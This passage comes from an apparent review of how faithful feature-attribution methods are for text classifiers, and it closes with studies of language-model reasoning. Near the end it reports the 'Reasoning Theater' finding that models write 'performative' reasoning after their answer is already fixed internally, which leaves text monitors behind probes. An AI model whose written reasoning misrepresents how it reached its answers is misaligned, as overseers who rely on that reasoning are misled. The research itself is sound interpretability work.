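One of their observations resembles the three-word example. They scored each word by how far the model's confidence fell without it, then removed the least important word and scored the rest again. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed one supposedly unimportant word. In the three-word function, deleting "superb" has no effect while "wonderful" is present, but lowers the output by .9 once "wonderful" is gone. Scores for single words can't show such dependencies until one of the words is missing.

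*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives a more direct way to count pieces of evidence. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of words that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when average embeddings replace all the other words. After finding one subset, the procedure hides those words and searches the rest of the text for another. It stops when the remaining words can no longer keep the output above the threshold. With a threshold of .85, the three-word function has two subsets when all the words are present ("superb" alone and "wonderful" alone), but only one when "wonderful" is absent.

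They applied this to beer reviews and an LSTM that predicted aroma ratings between 0 and 1. One positive review contained three separate subsets, each enough for a predicted rating of at least .85. But most of the reviews with strongly positive or negative predictions had only one or two. The subsets had a median length of 3.9% of the review, and some were a single word, such as "awful" or "vomit".

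This is mixed evidence for the hypothesis. Some strong predictions clearly rest on redundant evidence, but three or more separate subsets seem uncommon. The counts are somewhat conservative, because the subsets can't share words and the search doesn't try every combination. A strongly predicted review isn't necessarily easy to learn, and the procedure skips reviews below the threshold, so the results include no ambiguous reviews for comparison.

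### Several explanations for one prediction

Jukić and colleagues connect redundancy with the Rashomon effect, in which many different models can fit the same data about equally well. They credit the idea to a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman. Carter and colleagues saw something like this effect when they trained a second type of network on the beer reviews. It predicted ratings about as well as the LSTM, but the words that sufficed for one network were usually insufficient for the other.

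In Jukić and colleagues' view, the effect can explain why an easy text has several plausible explanations, but it doesn't justify unfaithful ones, because a trained model has only one faithful explanation for each prediction.

Even if there is only one, a single score per word may be unable to express it. In the three-word example, the accurate explanation is that either "superb" or "wonderful" would have sufficed. Consider a different function in which the model needs both words:

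$$g(x_1, x_2, x_3) = .9\,x_1 x_2 + .1\,x_3$$

With all three words present, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value again give .45, .45 and .1, so their scores don't show whether either word would be enough or both are necessary. Gradient times input does show this, because it gives 0, 0 and .1 for the first function and .9, .9 and .1 for the second. Here, the difference between the methods provides information that neither set of scores provides by itself. There may be only one faithful explanation, and it may not be a ranking.

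In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The limit concerns using these methods to learn how a model would respond to a change in one feature, for example whether the output would rise or fall. Linear here means that if the model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

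With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the reference. One function may still be rising at $x$ while another has already peaked and is falling. If their outputs match at both points, they get the same score, so a user can't tell from the score whether the output would rise or fall if the feature moved further from the reference.

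Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks are flexible enough to create such pairs for any local behaviour one might want to distinguish. For any rule that guesses the behaviour from the score, the lowest success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing without the score. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and the plain gradient correctly answers the question for small enough changes.

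This is a worst case over all models that a network could represent. Trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight tabular and image datasets, none of which contained text. Integrated Gradients and SHAP again performed close to random guessing, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets.

The theorem doesn't compare saliency methods or sort instances by difficulty, so it gives no reason to expect lower agreement on easy instances. If anything, it weakens the case for relying on agreement. In the proof, every complete and linear method gives the same score to a feature of a single model, and that score could be any number. The methods would then agree perfectly about the feature, but the user couldn't learn from their scores how the output responds to it.

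Later papers sometimes overstate what the theorem proves. Sarpong and Commey conclude from it that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't imply this. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that no attribution method can have both completeness and linearity, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

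Caraker and colleagues prove a different result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the change in output. If one model relies more on the first of two features and an equally good model relies more on the second, any fixed ranking of the two is wrong about one of the models. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and propose averaging scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

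Redundant words are an example of this. If "superb" and "wonderful" often occur together in the training reviews, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on "superb", and another may produce one that relies mostly on "wonderful". But the result concerns the overall importance of features across retrained models. Jukić and colleagues compared several methods on the same trained model and text before averaging over five training runs, so differences between the runs can't explain why the methods disagreed within each one.

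### One shortcut instead of many clues

On an opposing view, a text may be easy because it contains one piece of evidence that the model learns to use very early, rather than many pieces. That evidence could be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. If nearly every review that mentions a certain director is positive, the model can classify those reviews correctly from the first epoch by relying on the name. A word that is relevant to the task, such as "awful", could have the same effect. Carter and colleagues' one-word subsets show that a single word can be enough for a strong prediction, but they don't show that the model learned to use that word early.

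On this view, saliency methods should agree on easy texts. One word gets a high score, the others get almost nothing, and Pearson's correlation is close to 1 as long as the methods identify the same word. They should also agree on many hard-to-learn texts, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. For example, in the sarcastic line "a wonderful way to waste two hours", the methods should all give "wonderful" the high score.

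The published averages point the other way, with agreement low for both easy and hard instances and highest for ambiguous ones. Redundant evidence fits this pattern better, assuming that many hard instances contain several clues for the wrong label. A shortcut could still be responsible if it isn't confined to one word. For example, a model might recognize the general style of a plot summary from small signs throughout the text. The scores would then be spread over many words, and it would be hard to distinguish the shortcut from redundant evidence by agreement alone.

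The differences between datasets give less support to redundancy as an explanation. Long IMDB reviews have far more room for repeated evidence than the short questions in TREC, many of which a model could probably classify from a single word such as "who". If redundancy were the main cause, easy IMDB reviews should have clearly lower agreement than easy TREC questions, and the gap between easy and ambiguous texts should be larger on IMDB. Agreement on easy texts is nearly the same on both, at .34 and .33, and the gap is smaller on IMDB, at .08 compared with .17. This comparison is only suggestive, because text length also affects the correlation in other ways, but it is a reason not to infer redundancy from low agreement alone.

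Counting sufficient subsets in each group would be a better test. The standard procedure only searches texts whose full prediction reaches the threshold, which would exclude many ambiguous texts. One could instead search every text for subsets that support either label, using the same threshold throughout. Hiding the words for one label will often push an ambiguous text above the threshold for the other. The comparison should also match texts by length, since longer texts can contain more subsets.

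The hypothesis predicts that a typical easy text has two or more separate subsets for the same label, and that a typical ambiguous text has at least one for each label. It also predicts that, among easy texts of similar length and confidence, saliency methods agree less as the number of subsets rises. If the counts differed between easy and ambiguous texts but were unrelated to agreement, easy texts would still be redundant, but the redundancy would not explain why the methods disagree.

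The low agreement would be more worrying if predictions on most easy texts turned out to depend on just one subset of a word or two. The methods would then have no surplus evidence over which they could reasonably divide the credit differently, and an average correlation of .30 would suggest that some of them often fail to identify that word or phrase.

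## Tests that remove, plant or perturb evidence

Agreement compares saliency methods with one another, so it can't expose an error that they share. Other tests change the text or the training data and check how the model responds. If "great" produced the prediction for the Rashomon review, removing it should lower the predicted probability. However, a well-supported prediction can survive the loss of its most important word, so a low score doesn't always mean a poor explanation. Low scores on familiar text therefore may not independently confirm that explanations are worse there.

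### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests take the tokens that a saliency method scores highest. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when one removes these tokens, and sufficiency is how well the probability holds up when one keeps only them. DeYoung and colleagues proposed both measures in 2020. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, define them so that higher is better:

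$$\text{comp}(R) = \max\bigl(0, \, p(x) - p(x \setminus R)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{suff}(R) = 1 - \max\bigl(0, \, p(x) - p(R)\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the set of selected tokens, $x \setminus R$ is the text without them, and $p$ is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text.

Both scores depend on what the model predicts when it has no text at all. If it already favours "positive" for an input of all-zero embeddings, the words of a positive review have little left to add. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore rescale the scores, following Carton and colleagues:

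$$\text{normcomp}(R) = \frac{\text{comp}(R)}{1 - \text{suff}(0)} \qquad\qquad \text{normsuff}(R) = \frac{\text{suff}(R) - \text{suff}(0)}{1 - \text{suff}(0)}$$

The denominator is the fall in probability when every embedding is zero.

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of .98 for a full review, .60 without the two highest-scoring words, .90 with only those two words, and .50 for the all-zero input. Comprehensiveness is .38, or .79 after dividing by .48, the drop from the full review to the all-zero input. Sufficiency is .92, or .83 after rescaling. Because the result depends on how many tokens one selects, Chrysostomou and Aletras repeat the calculation with the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

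### The effect of confidence and redundancy

A correct explanation can get very different scores on an easy text and an ambiguous one. Suppose two texts have three words each, and the model's score $z$, which determines the predicted probability, is the sum of the words' contributions. The strongest word contributes 3 in both texts, and the saliency method correctly ranks it first.

| Text | Contributions | Full text | Strongest word removed | Only strongest word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
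|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3, 2, 1 | .998 | .953 | .953 | .04 | .96 |
| Ambiguous | 3, −2, −0.5 | .622 | .076 | .953 | .55 | 1.00 |

Comprehensiveness is about 12 times as high on the ambiguous text, although the explanation is equally accurate on both. On the easy text, the other two words keep the model almost certain after the strongest one is removed. Anyone who compared the raw scores would wrongly conclude that saliency methods fail on easy texts.

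Comprehensiveness can make good explanations of easy texts look bad, whereas sufficiency can make bad ones look good. Suppose the method wrongly picks the second word instead of the first. On the ambiguous text, sufficiency falls from 1.00 to .50, but on the easy text it falls only from .96 to .88, because the second word also supports the label. When evidence is redundant, many selections are sufficient, including poor ones.

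Rescaling by the all-zero input does not solve this, and it makes scores for low-confidence predictions more sensitive to chance differences. If the full text has a probability of .55 and the all-zero input .50, the denominator is only .05, so a chance difference of .02 in the probability for the selected words changes normalized sufficiency by .40. If the full-text probability is .98 instead, the same difference changes it by .04. If the all-zero input gets a higher probability than the full text, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

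### Normalizing by the best and worst possible rankings

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, propose comparing each explanation with the best and worst that any explanation could achieve for the same model and text. They remove the tokens one at a time, in an order $r$, until none are left, and average the fall in the model's output $f$ over all $N$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC}(r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[ f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i}) \bigr]$$

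AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and $r_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens in the order. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring tokens first gives their version of sufficiency, for which lower is better.

Two of their examples show the effect of redundancy. Each has four features, all present:

$$f_3 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4) \qquad\qquad f_4 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$$

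In $f_3$, either feature of a pair is enough. Removing $x_1$ changes nothing, removing $x_2$ as well lowers the output by .7, removing $x_3$ has no further effect, and removing $x_4$ brings the total fall to 1. The fall averages .6 over the four steps, and no other order does better. In $f_4$, removing one feature cancels its pair, so the best order gives .925. A perfect explanation of $f_3$, the redundant function, therefore scores lower than a perfect explanation of $f_4$.

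Even without interactions between features, comprehensiveness depends on how the evidence is spread across them. For a linear model with weights of .2, .3, .1 and .4, the correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of .75. With weights of 0, .1, .7 and .2, it has .90, because removing the top-ranked feature takes away most of the output.

Edin and colleagues then rescale the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1:

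$$\text{NAOPC}(r) = \frac{\text{AOPC}(r) - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

This works as intended on the three-word texts. A correct ranking gets 1 on both, although the upper limit is .27 for the easy text and .39 for the ambiguous one.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, and 12 tokens can be ordered in about 479 million ways. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orders token by token and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for most of their datasets, but the news dataset AG News needed 1,000.

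They tested eight explanation methods on twelve publicly available language models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on the raw score was around .3 for one model and .8 for another, so a score of .25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. The limit also varied between texts for the same model.

Normalization mostly affected comparisons between models. Kendall's tau between the raw and normalized rankings of the explanation methods was at least .81 on every dataset. When models were ranked by comprehensiveness, tau ranged from .93 on IMDB to .25 on AG News. When they were ranked by sufficiency, it was only .43 on SST-2 and .47 on Yelp. Edin and colleagues identify eleven published studies that compare raw scores across models or settings, including Chrysostomou and Aletras's, and question their conclusions. They did not recompute those studies' results,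 so it is unknown how many would change.

Since the limits are specific to each text, the same method could compare easy and ambiguous instances. The normalized score would need careful interpretation when the two limits are nearly equal, because small errors then change it greatly. Also, the best order is the one that most lowers the output as tokens are removed, and it may not be the most accurate account of the original prediction.

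### Text from another domain

Text can be roughly defined as typical if it resembles the model's training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT on one dataset and tested the explanations on that dataset and two related ones. They did this with two groups of three datasets, one of film, restaurant and business reviews (SST, IMDB and Yelp) and one of Amazon product reviews, which gave six comparisons within a domain and twelve across domains. They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar text, where the model also classifies less accurately.

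In many cases, the scores were higher there, but so were the scores for a random explanation, which assigns importance to tokens by chance. The table shows normalized comprehensiveness averaged over the six familiar and twelve unfamiliar test sets. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

| Explanation | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Familiar, relative to random | Unfamiliar, relative to random |
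|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .18 | .22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepLIFT | .20 | .23 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | .23 | .26 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Scaled attention | .39 | .45 | 2.20 | 2.05 |

Explanations have worse raw scores on familiar text, which resembles the low agreement on easy instances, but they do slightly better on familiar text relative to random selection. For Integrated Gradients, the raw score was higher on unfamiliar text in eight of the twelve comparisons, while the ratio to random selection was lower in ten, though some of these differences are within rounding error.

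A possible reason is that familiar texts give a model more evidence than it needs. Removing random words did the least damage (.12) when the model trained on Yelp classified other Yelp reviews, where its F1 was 96.9. The same model was less accurate on IMDB and SST, and random removal did more damage there (.19 and .17). However, the texts in these datasets also differ in length. SST contains single sentences, in which 2% of the tokens is less than one word.

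Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading and recommend trusting an explanation method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random selection. Several methods fail that test. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of pantry products, random selection scored .27 for comprehensiveness, against .25 for DeepLIFT and .22 for plain attention.

A random baseline only partly corrects for how easily a prediction changes in general. In the three-word texts, removing the strongest word lowers the probability 2.1 times as much as removing a random word on the easy text and 3 times as much on the ambiguous one, even though the explanation is correct for both. The result can also depend on whether the comparison uses a ratio or a difference. For scaled attention, the ratio to random is lower on unfamiliar text, but the difference from random is slightly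 larger, at .23 compared with .21.

A later study, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023), appears to contradict these results. It reports higher scores on familiar text for every training dataset except Yelp. The study used the same six datasets but trained BERT with REGEX, a method that penalizes large gradients, makes predictions more stable under small changes to the embeddings, and pushes the model's attention weights towards its Integrated Gradients scores.

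The results conflict mostly because they come from different models. Li and colleagues report the same figures for ordinary BERT as the 2022 study, so the new pattern can only come from REGEX. During training, REGEX also masks the lowest-scoring words of texts from the training domain. This resembles the sufficiency test, so the model may have learned to handle such inputs best in that domain. The pattern is also less consistent than Li and colleagues' summary suggests. For the model trained on SST, all five explanation methods had higher comprehensiveness on IMDB and Yelp than on SST.

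The REGEX results also show that a raw score can improve without a better explanation. On pantry products, REGEX raised the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients from .27 to .52, but random selection's rose from .25 to .55, so Integrated Gradients went from slightly better than chance to slightly worse. DeepLIFT's score on the same data rose from .19 to .82, more than a general change in the model's sensitivity can explain.

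### Text from a later period

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, varied the date of the texts instead of their domain. They trained BERT on the earlier part of each of six datasets, then tested it on other texts from the same period and on two sets of later texts. X-FACT and FactCheck contain claims and stories to check for misinformation. The table gives comprehensiveness as a ratio to random selection, for the same-period and latest test sets.

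| Dataset | F1, same | F1, latest | Integrated Gradients, same | Integrated Gradients, latest | DeepLIFT, same | DeepLIFT, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1 | 85.5 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 | 38.2 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 | 73.5 | 1.96 | 0.91 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Amazon digital music | 69.3 | 58.2 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Amazon pantry | 69.6 | 68.1 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
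| Yelp | 60.3 | 61.0 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 1.31 |

The scores did not rise and fall with classification accuracy. On digital music, F1 fell by 11 points while the ratio for Integrated Gradients barely changed. On FactCheck, F1 rose slightly, but both methods went from clearly better than random selection to worse than random. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect of time depends on the explanation method. Judging by these figures, it seems to depend at least as much on the dataset.

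Part of the apparent conflict with the cross-domain results comes from the choice of score. Raw comprehensiveness rose on unfamiliar domains, but the ratio for Integrated Gradients fell only a little, and on later texts the ratio was nearly constant in four of the six datasets. Neither study provides evidence that explanations are generally worse on familiar text when scores are compared with those for random selection. Both studies are also only indirect evidence about easy instances, since a later or out-of-domain text can be easy, and every familiar test set contains ambiguous texts.

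In the same data, two methods from the agreement study were not consistently better than random selection on texts from the training period. The ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.19 for Grad-SHAP and from 0.77 to 1.16 for Deep-SHAP. If the same was true on DistilBERT, we could learn little about the other methods from their low agreement with these two. But Grad-SHAP agreed fairly well with Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT, which would be surprising if only one of them was informative. The implementations or their reference inputs may have differed.

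Zhao and colleagues also doubt that sufficiency measures faithfulness. They trained new classifiers on only the top 20% of tokens selected by each method. On AG News, DeepLIFT's tokens were less sufficient than random ones, with a ratio of 0.93, while those of gradient times input had a ratio of 1.32. Yet the classifier trained on DeepLIFT's tokens reached an F1 of 86.7, compared with 81.5 for the one trained on gradient times input's tokens. DeepLIFT had found informative words that the original model couldn't use well in isolation. Its explanations may still be unfaithful, because a new classifier can learn from words that the original model ignored.

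### How well the scores work on single texts

Averages over a test set can hide how unreliable these scores are for individual texts. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, used five explanation methods and four datasets to check how often a real explanation scored higher than a random one for the same text. The real explanation scored higher 39.4% of the time on normalized comprehensiveness and 34.9% on normalized sufficiency, both below the 50% expected by chance.

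Ties may account for some of this, since they count as failures. Real explanations can also do better on average while doing worse on most texts, if they do much better on a few. A comparison of easy and ambiguous instances would therefore need many texts in each group, and should report the distribution of scores as well as the averages.

Zhao and Aletras attribute the poor performance partly to the removal of whole words, which produces inputs unlike the training texts. Their alternative sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. For comprehensiveness, more important words lose more of their numbers, so a word with an importance of .8 loses about 80% of them. This raised the success rates to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and 46.2% for sufficiency, which are still close to chance. The new scores also depend on how the importance values are scaled, because a method that gives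 every word a higher value erases more of the text.

### Explanations in more accurate models

If explanations are less faithful when a task is easy for a model, they might get worse as models improve. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, found something like this, but for image classifiers. They analysed 30,000 small networks trained with different settings, such as the optimizer and how initial weights were chosen. For each image, they measured how much changing a setting altered the prediction and how much it altered the explanation. The more an explanation reflects the prediction, the more closely the two changes should match.

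Karimi and colleagues compared the results with an ideal "explanation" that copies the prediction, which gives a correlation of 1. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was generally higher in more accurate models, but still only moderate. The team then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the explanations to estimate how much of the settings' influence on the explanation passes through the prediction. This amount fell further short of the ideal as accuracy increased.

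The ideal is questionable because two models can make the same prediction from different evidence, and faithful explanations should then differ. Accurate models make similar predictions, so more of the differences between their explanations could arise for this reason. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that the explanations became less faithful.

The study also compares different models, while the question about easy instances concerns different inputs to one model. For accurate and poor models alike, some images are easy and others are hard. The networks had only 4,970 parameters each, and none of the four datasets contained text. A closer comparison could use the same networks and group the images by how many networks classify them correctly.

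### Stability under small changes to the text

Another test checks whether an explanation survives edits that shouldn't matter, such as typing errors. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare two kinds of language model. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process the whole text at once, and they were tested with a final layer that outputs the label. Qwen and Llama are decoders, which predict the next token, and they received the task as an instruction.

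Zhang and colleagues explained each prediction by deleting each word in turn and recording the fall in the predicted label's probability. They then edited the text and checked whether the word causing the largest fall had changed. The edits included swapping letters, deleting words, changing word order, and translating the text into German and back. Six models, three datasets, 200 texts from each dataset and 18 kinds of edit gave 64,800 cases. The flip rate is the share of these cases in which the word causing the largest fall changed.

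| Model | Parameters | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, same predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | .475 | .471 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | .465 | .465 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | .147 | .125 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | .150 | .133 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | .119 | .105 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | .083 | .075 |

The encoders almost never changed their predicted label, but their top word changed nearly half the time. Zhang and colleagues present the last column as evidence that this instability isn't a by-product of changing predictions or of confidence. The column addresses changing predictions but doesn't hold confidence fixed, because a probability can fall from .99 to .55 without changing the label.

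A model's confidence could raise or lower the flip rate. If a text contains both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may have a tiny, nearly equal effect, so a typing error elsewhere can reverse their order. That would make explanations of easy texts look unstable. But if a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves the recorded probability unchanged, all the words tie. Zhang and colleagues break ties with a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word. Under that rule, the first word would rank highest before and after most edits, so the explanation would look stable even though it had identified nothing. They don't report how often ties occurred, so some of the decoders' advantage could come from this rule.

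The flip rate also depends on the type of edit. For encoders, it was .834 when words were deleted, but about .03 when words were replaced with synonyms or the text was translated into another language and back. Sometimes the deleted word is the top word itself, so a faithful explanation has to change. The published formula also compares the top word's position instead of the word itself. If the code does the same, deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even when the top word stays the same, because its position shifts by one.

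The decoders were also at least 56 times as large as the encoders, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that a stable explanation can still be misleading. Their decoders did the task from instructions and weren't trained over epochs on labelled examples, so they have no training confidence or variability. For such models, one could compare flip rates only across levels of prediction confidence or some other measure of difficulty.

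Retraining the model is another way to test stability. Li and colleagues trained ordinary BERT from four different random starts and compared the quarter of tokens that scaled attention ranked highest. The overlap between two runs, as a share of all tokens selected in either, ranged from .33 to .44 for ordinary BERT and from .41 to .56 with REGEX. Low overlap may again reflect real differences between the models.

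### Planted shortcuts

The tests so far have no known correct answer to check explanations against. A researcher can supply one by planting a shortcut in the training data. Li and colleagues mention Bastings and colleagues' protocol of this kind for text classifiers as a possible source of explanations known to be faithful.

Researchers can test a saliency method by adding an invented word, such as "zorb", to some of the positive training reviews and none of the negative ones. After training, they add the word to new negative reviews. If the model now classifies these as positive, it must be relying on "zorb", and a faithful saliency method should give that word a high score. This check is essential because a model may not use a planted word when the rest of the text already predicts the label well. Since the correct answer is known only for the planted word, the test doesn't show whether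 the method ranks the other words correctly.

Planted words would especially suit the question about easy texts, because the experimenter controls how much evidence each text contains. None of the removal or perturbation studies sorted its instances by training record, and natural texts that differ in difficulty also differ in length, style and vocabulary. An experimenter could instead make three versions of the same reviews. The first would contain one word that predicts the label, the second two words that each suffice to predict it, and the third two words that point to opposite labels, with the true label split evenly between them. The training records would show whether the first two versions are easy-to-learn and the third is ambiguous.

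If redundant evidence causes the low agreement, the methods should agree less on the second version than on the first. One could then check whether both planted words still get the highest scores. If they do, the methods are dividing credit differently between the right words. If ordinary words often outrank them, the explanations are unreliable precisely when the model had the most evidence.

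## Explanations and reasoning written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. In most studies of this text, an "easy" question is one that the model can usually answer without help, whereas an easy-to-learn instance is one that a classifier learned early in training. The text also doesn't give each token a score, as saliency methods do. Results on written explanations can therefore offer an analogy to the low agreement between saliency methods on easy-to-learn instances, but they can't replicate it.

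### Explaining easy and hard instances

In an early study, *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) ranked the instances of WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank task, by difficulty, which they measured by RoBERTa-large's confidence during training. Crowdworkers explained the correct answers to the 500 easiest instances, the 500 hardest and 100 near the median. They had to write general rules, such as "If X is larger than Y, then X does not fit in Y", which kept them from merely repeating the answer.

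GPT-3 wrote rules for 100 easy instances, 100 hard instances and instances near the median. Its prompt contained the correct answer and five similar instances with human explanations. Other crowdworkers then compared its rule for each instance with the human one, judging which was more grammatical, which better supported the answer and which applied more widely.

On easy instances, GPT-3's rules supported the answer about as well as human-written rules did, but the human rules won 20 percentage points more of the comparisons on how widely the rules applied. On hard instances, the human rules led by 40 points on support and 38 on how widely they applied. GPT-3's rules were as grammatical as the human ones on both easy and hard instances.

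In one hard sentence, Justin spent less on dog food than Eric because one of them had a puppy. GPT-3's rule was that someone with a Y at home will spend less on Y. It left out the fact that a puppy eats less than a dog, which the human rule included.

The prompts could have caused the gap, because they contained hard examples when GPT-3 explained hard instances. Saha and colleagues tested this by using easy examples instead. Judges preferred the support from the hard-example prompt 20% of the time and the support from the easy-example prompt 18% of the time, and called the rest ties. Wrong labels are also unlikely to explain much of the gap, since the team discarded instances whose labels the crowdworkers disputed. People found the hard instances difficult to explain too, and only about two-thirds of their rules were general enough.

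This evidence covers only plausibility, because GPT-3 was given the answer to justify and made no prediction of its own that its rules could be faithful to. The study also has no separate ambiguous group, because the most ambiguous instances were typically among the hardest, so it can't show whether written explanations are best in the middle of the difficulty range, where saliency methods agree most. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

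### When the answer precedes the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the text it writes before answering. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how early in a model's reasoning its final answer can be predicted. They tested two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

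They predicted the model's final answer from partial reasoning in three ways. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which did not rely on what the text explicitly stated. The second was forced answering, which cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that read the partial text and named the option the reasoning had reached, if any.

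If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model keeps writing as though the question were open when its internal state already points to one option. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it by comparing how fast the two accuracies rise over the course of the reasoning:

$$\text{performativity} = \bigl| \Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}} \bigr|$$

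Here $\Delta$ is the average slope of each method's accuracy. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from .85 to .95 between the start and end of the reasoning, while the monitor's rises from .20 to .95. The slopes are .10 and .75, so performativity is .65. If both accuracies instead rise from .30 to .80, performativity is 0.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
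|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | .012 | .010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | .435 | .334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | .227 | .185 |

The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and more moderate for GPT-OSS. Forced answering, which needs no training, gives similar figures, so the contrast isn't just a result of how the team trained the probe.

These numbers don't measure the share of the text that is performative, since a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also give a performativity of 0. R1 didn't need all of its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, despite the score of .012. When Boppana and colleagues stopped it as soon as the probe was 80% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy with half the tokens.

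Signs of doubt in R1's reasoning on MMLU carried some information about the model's internal state. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. In one of these, about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. But across these confident responses, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization in only 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others.

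MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in the kind of thinking they require as well as in difficulty, so comparing results on the two doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Comparing R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs avoids this problem, because all the models answered the same MMLU questions. At the start of the reasoning, the probes were less accurate for the smaller models than for R1. Whether the reasoning comes after the answer therefore seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model.

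### Planted errors

Later text may still affect an answer that can be predicted early. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, openly correct it or follow it to a wrong answer.

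The table shows how often each happened with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

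The split between ignoring and correcting an error depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that classified the responses. The last column is more reliable, but its figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. When two people classified a random sample, they found that the model followed the error in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The datasets stay in the same order, but the difference between the two harder ones is smaller.

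The kind of error planted also differed between datasets, but this doesn't explain the low rate on GSM8K. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators on GSM8K, and inserted false statements on the other two datasets, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. When they inserted false statements on GSM8K as well, the model followed only 6.5% of them. When they changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, it followed 64.5%.

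The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, because the format and the kinds of error were the same for all of them. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. However, the higher rate may not mean that the text served as reasoning. Questions about global facts mostly ask for a piece of knowledge, so they leave little to work out in steps, and a model that lacks the fact may accept whatever is in the text.

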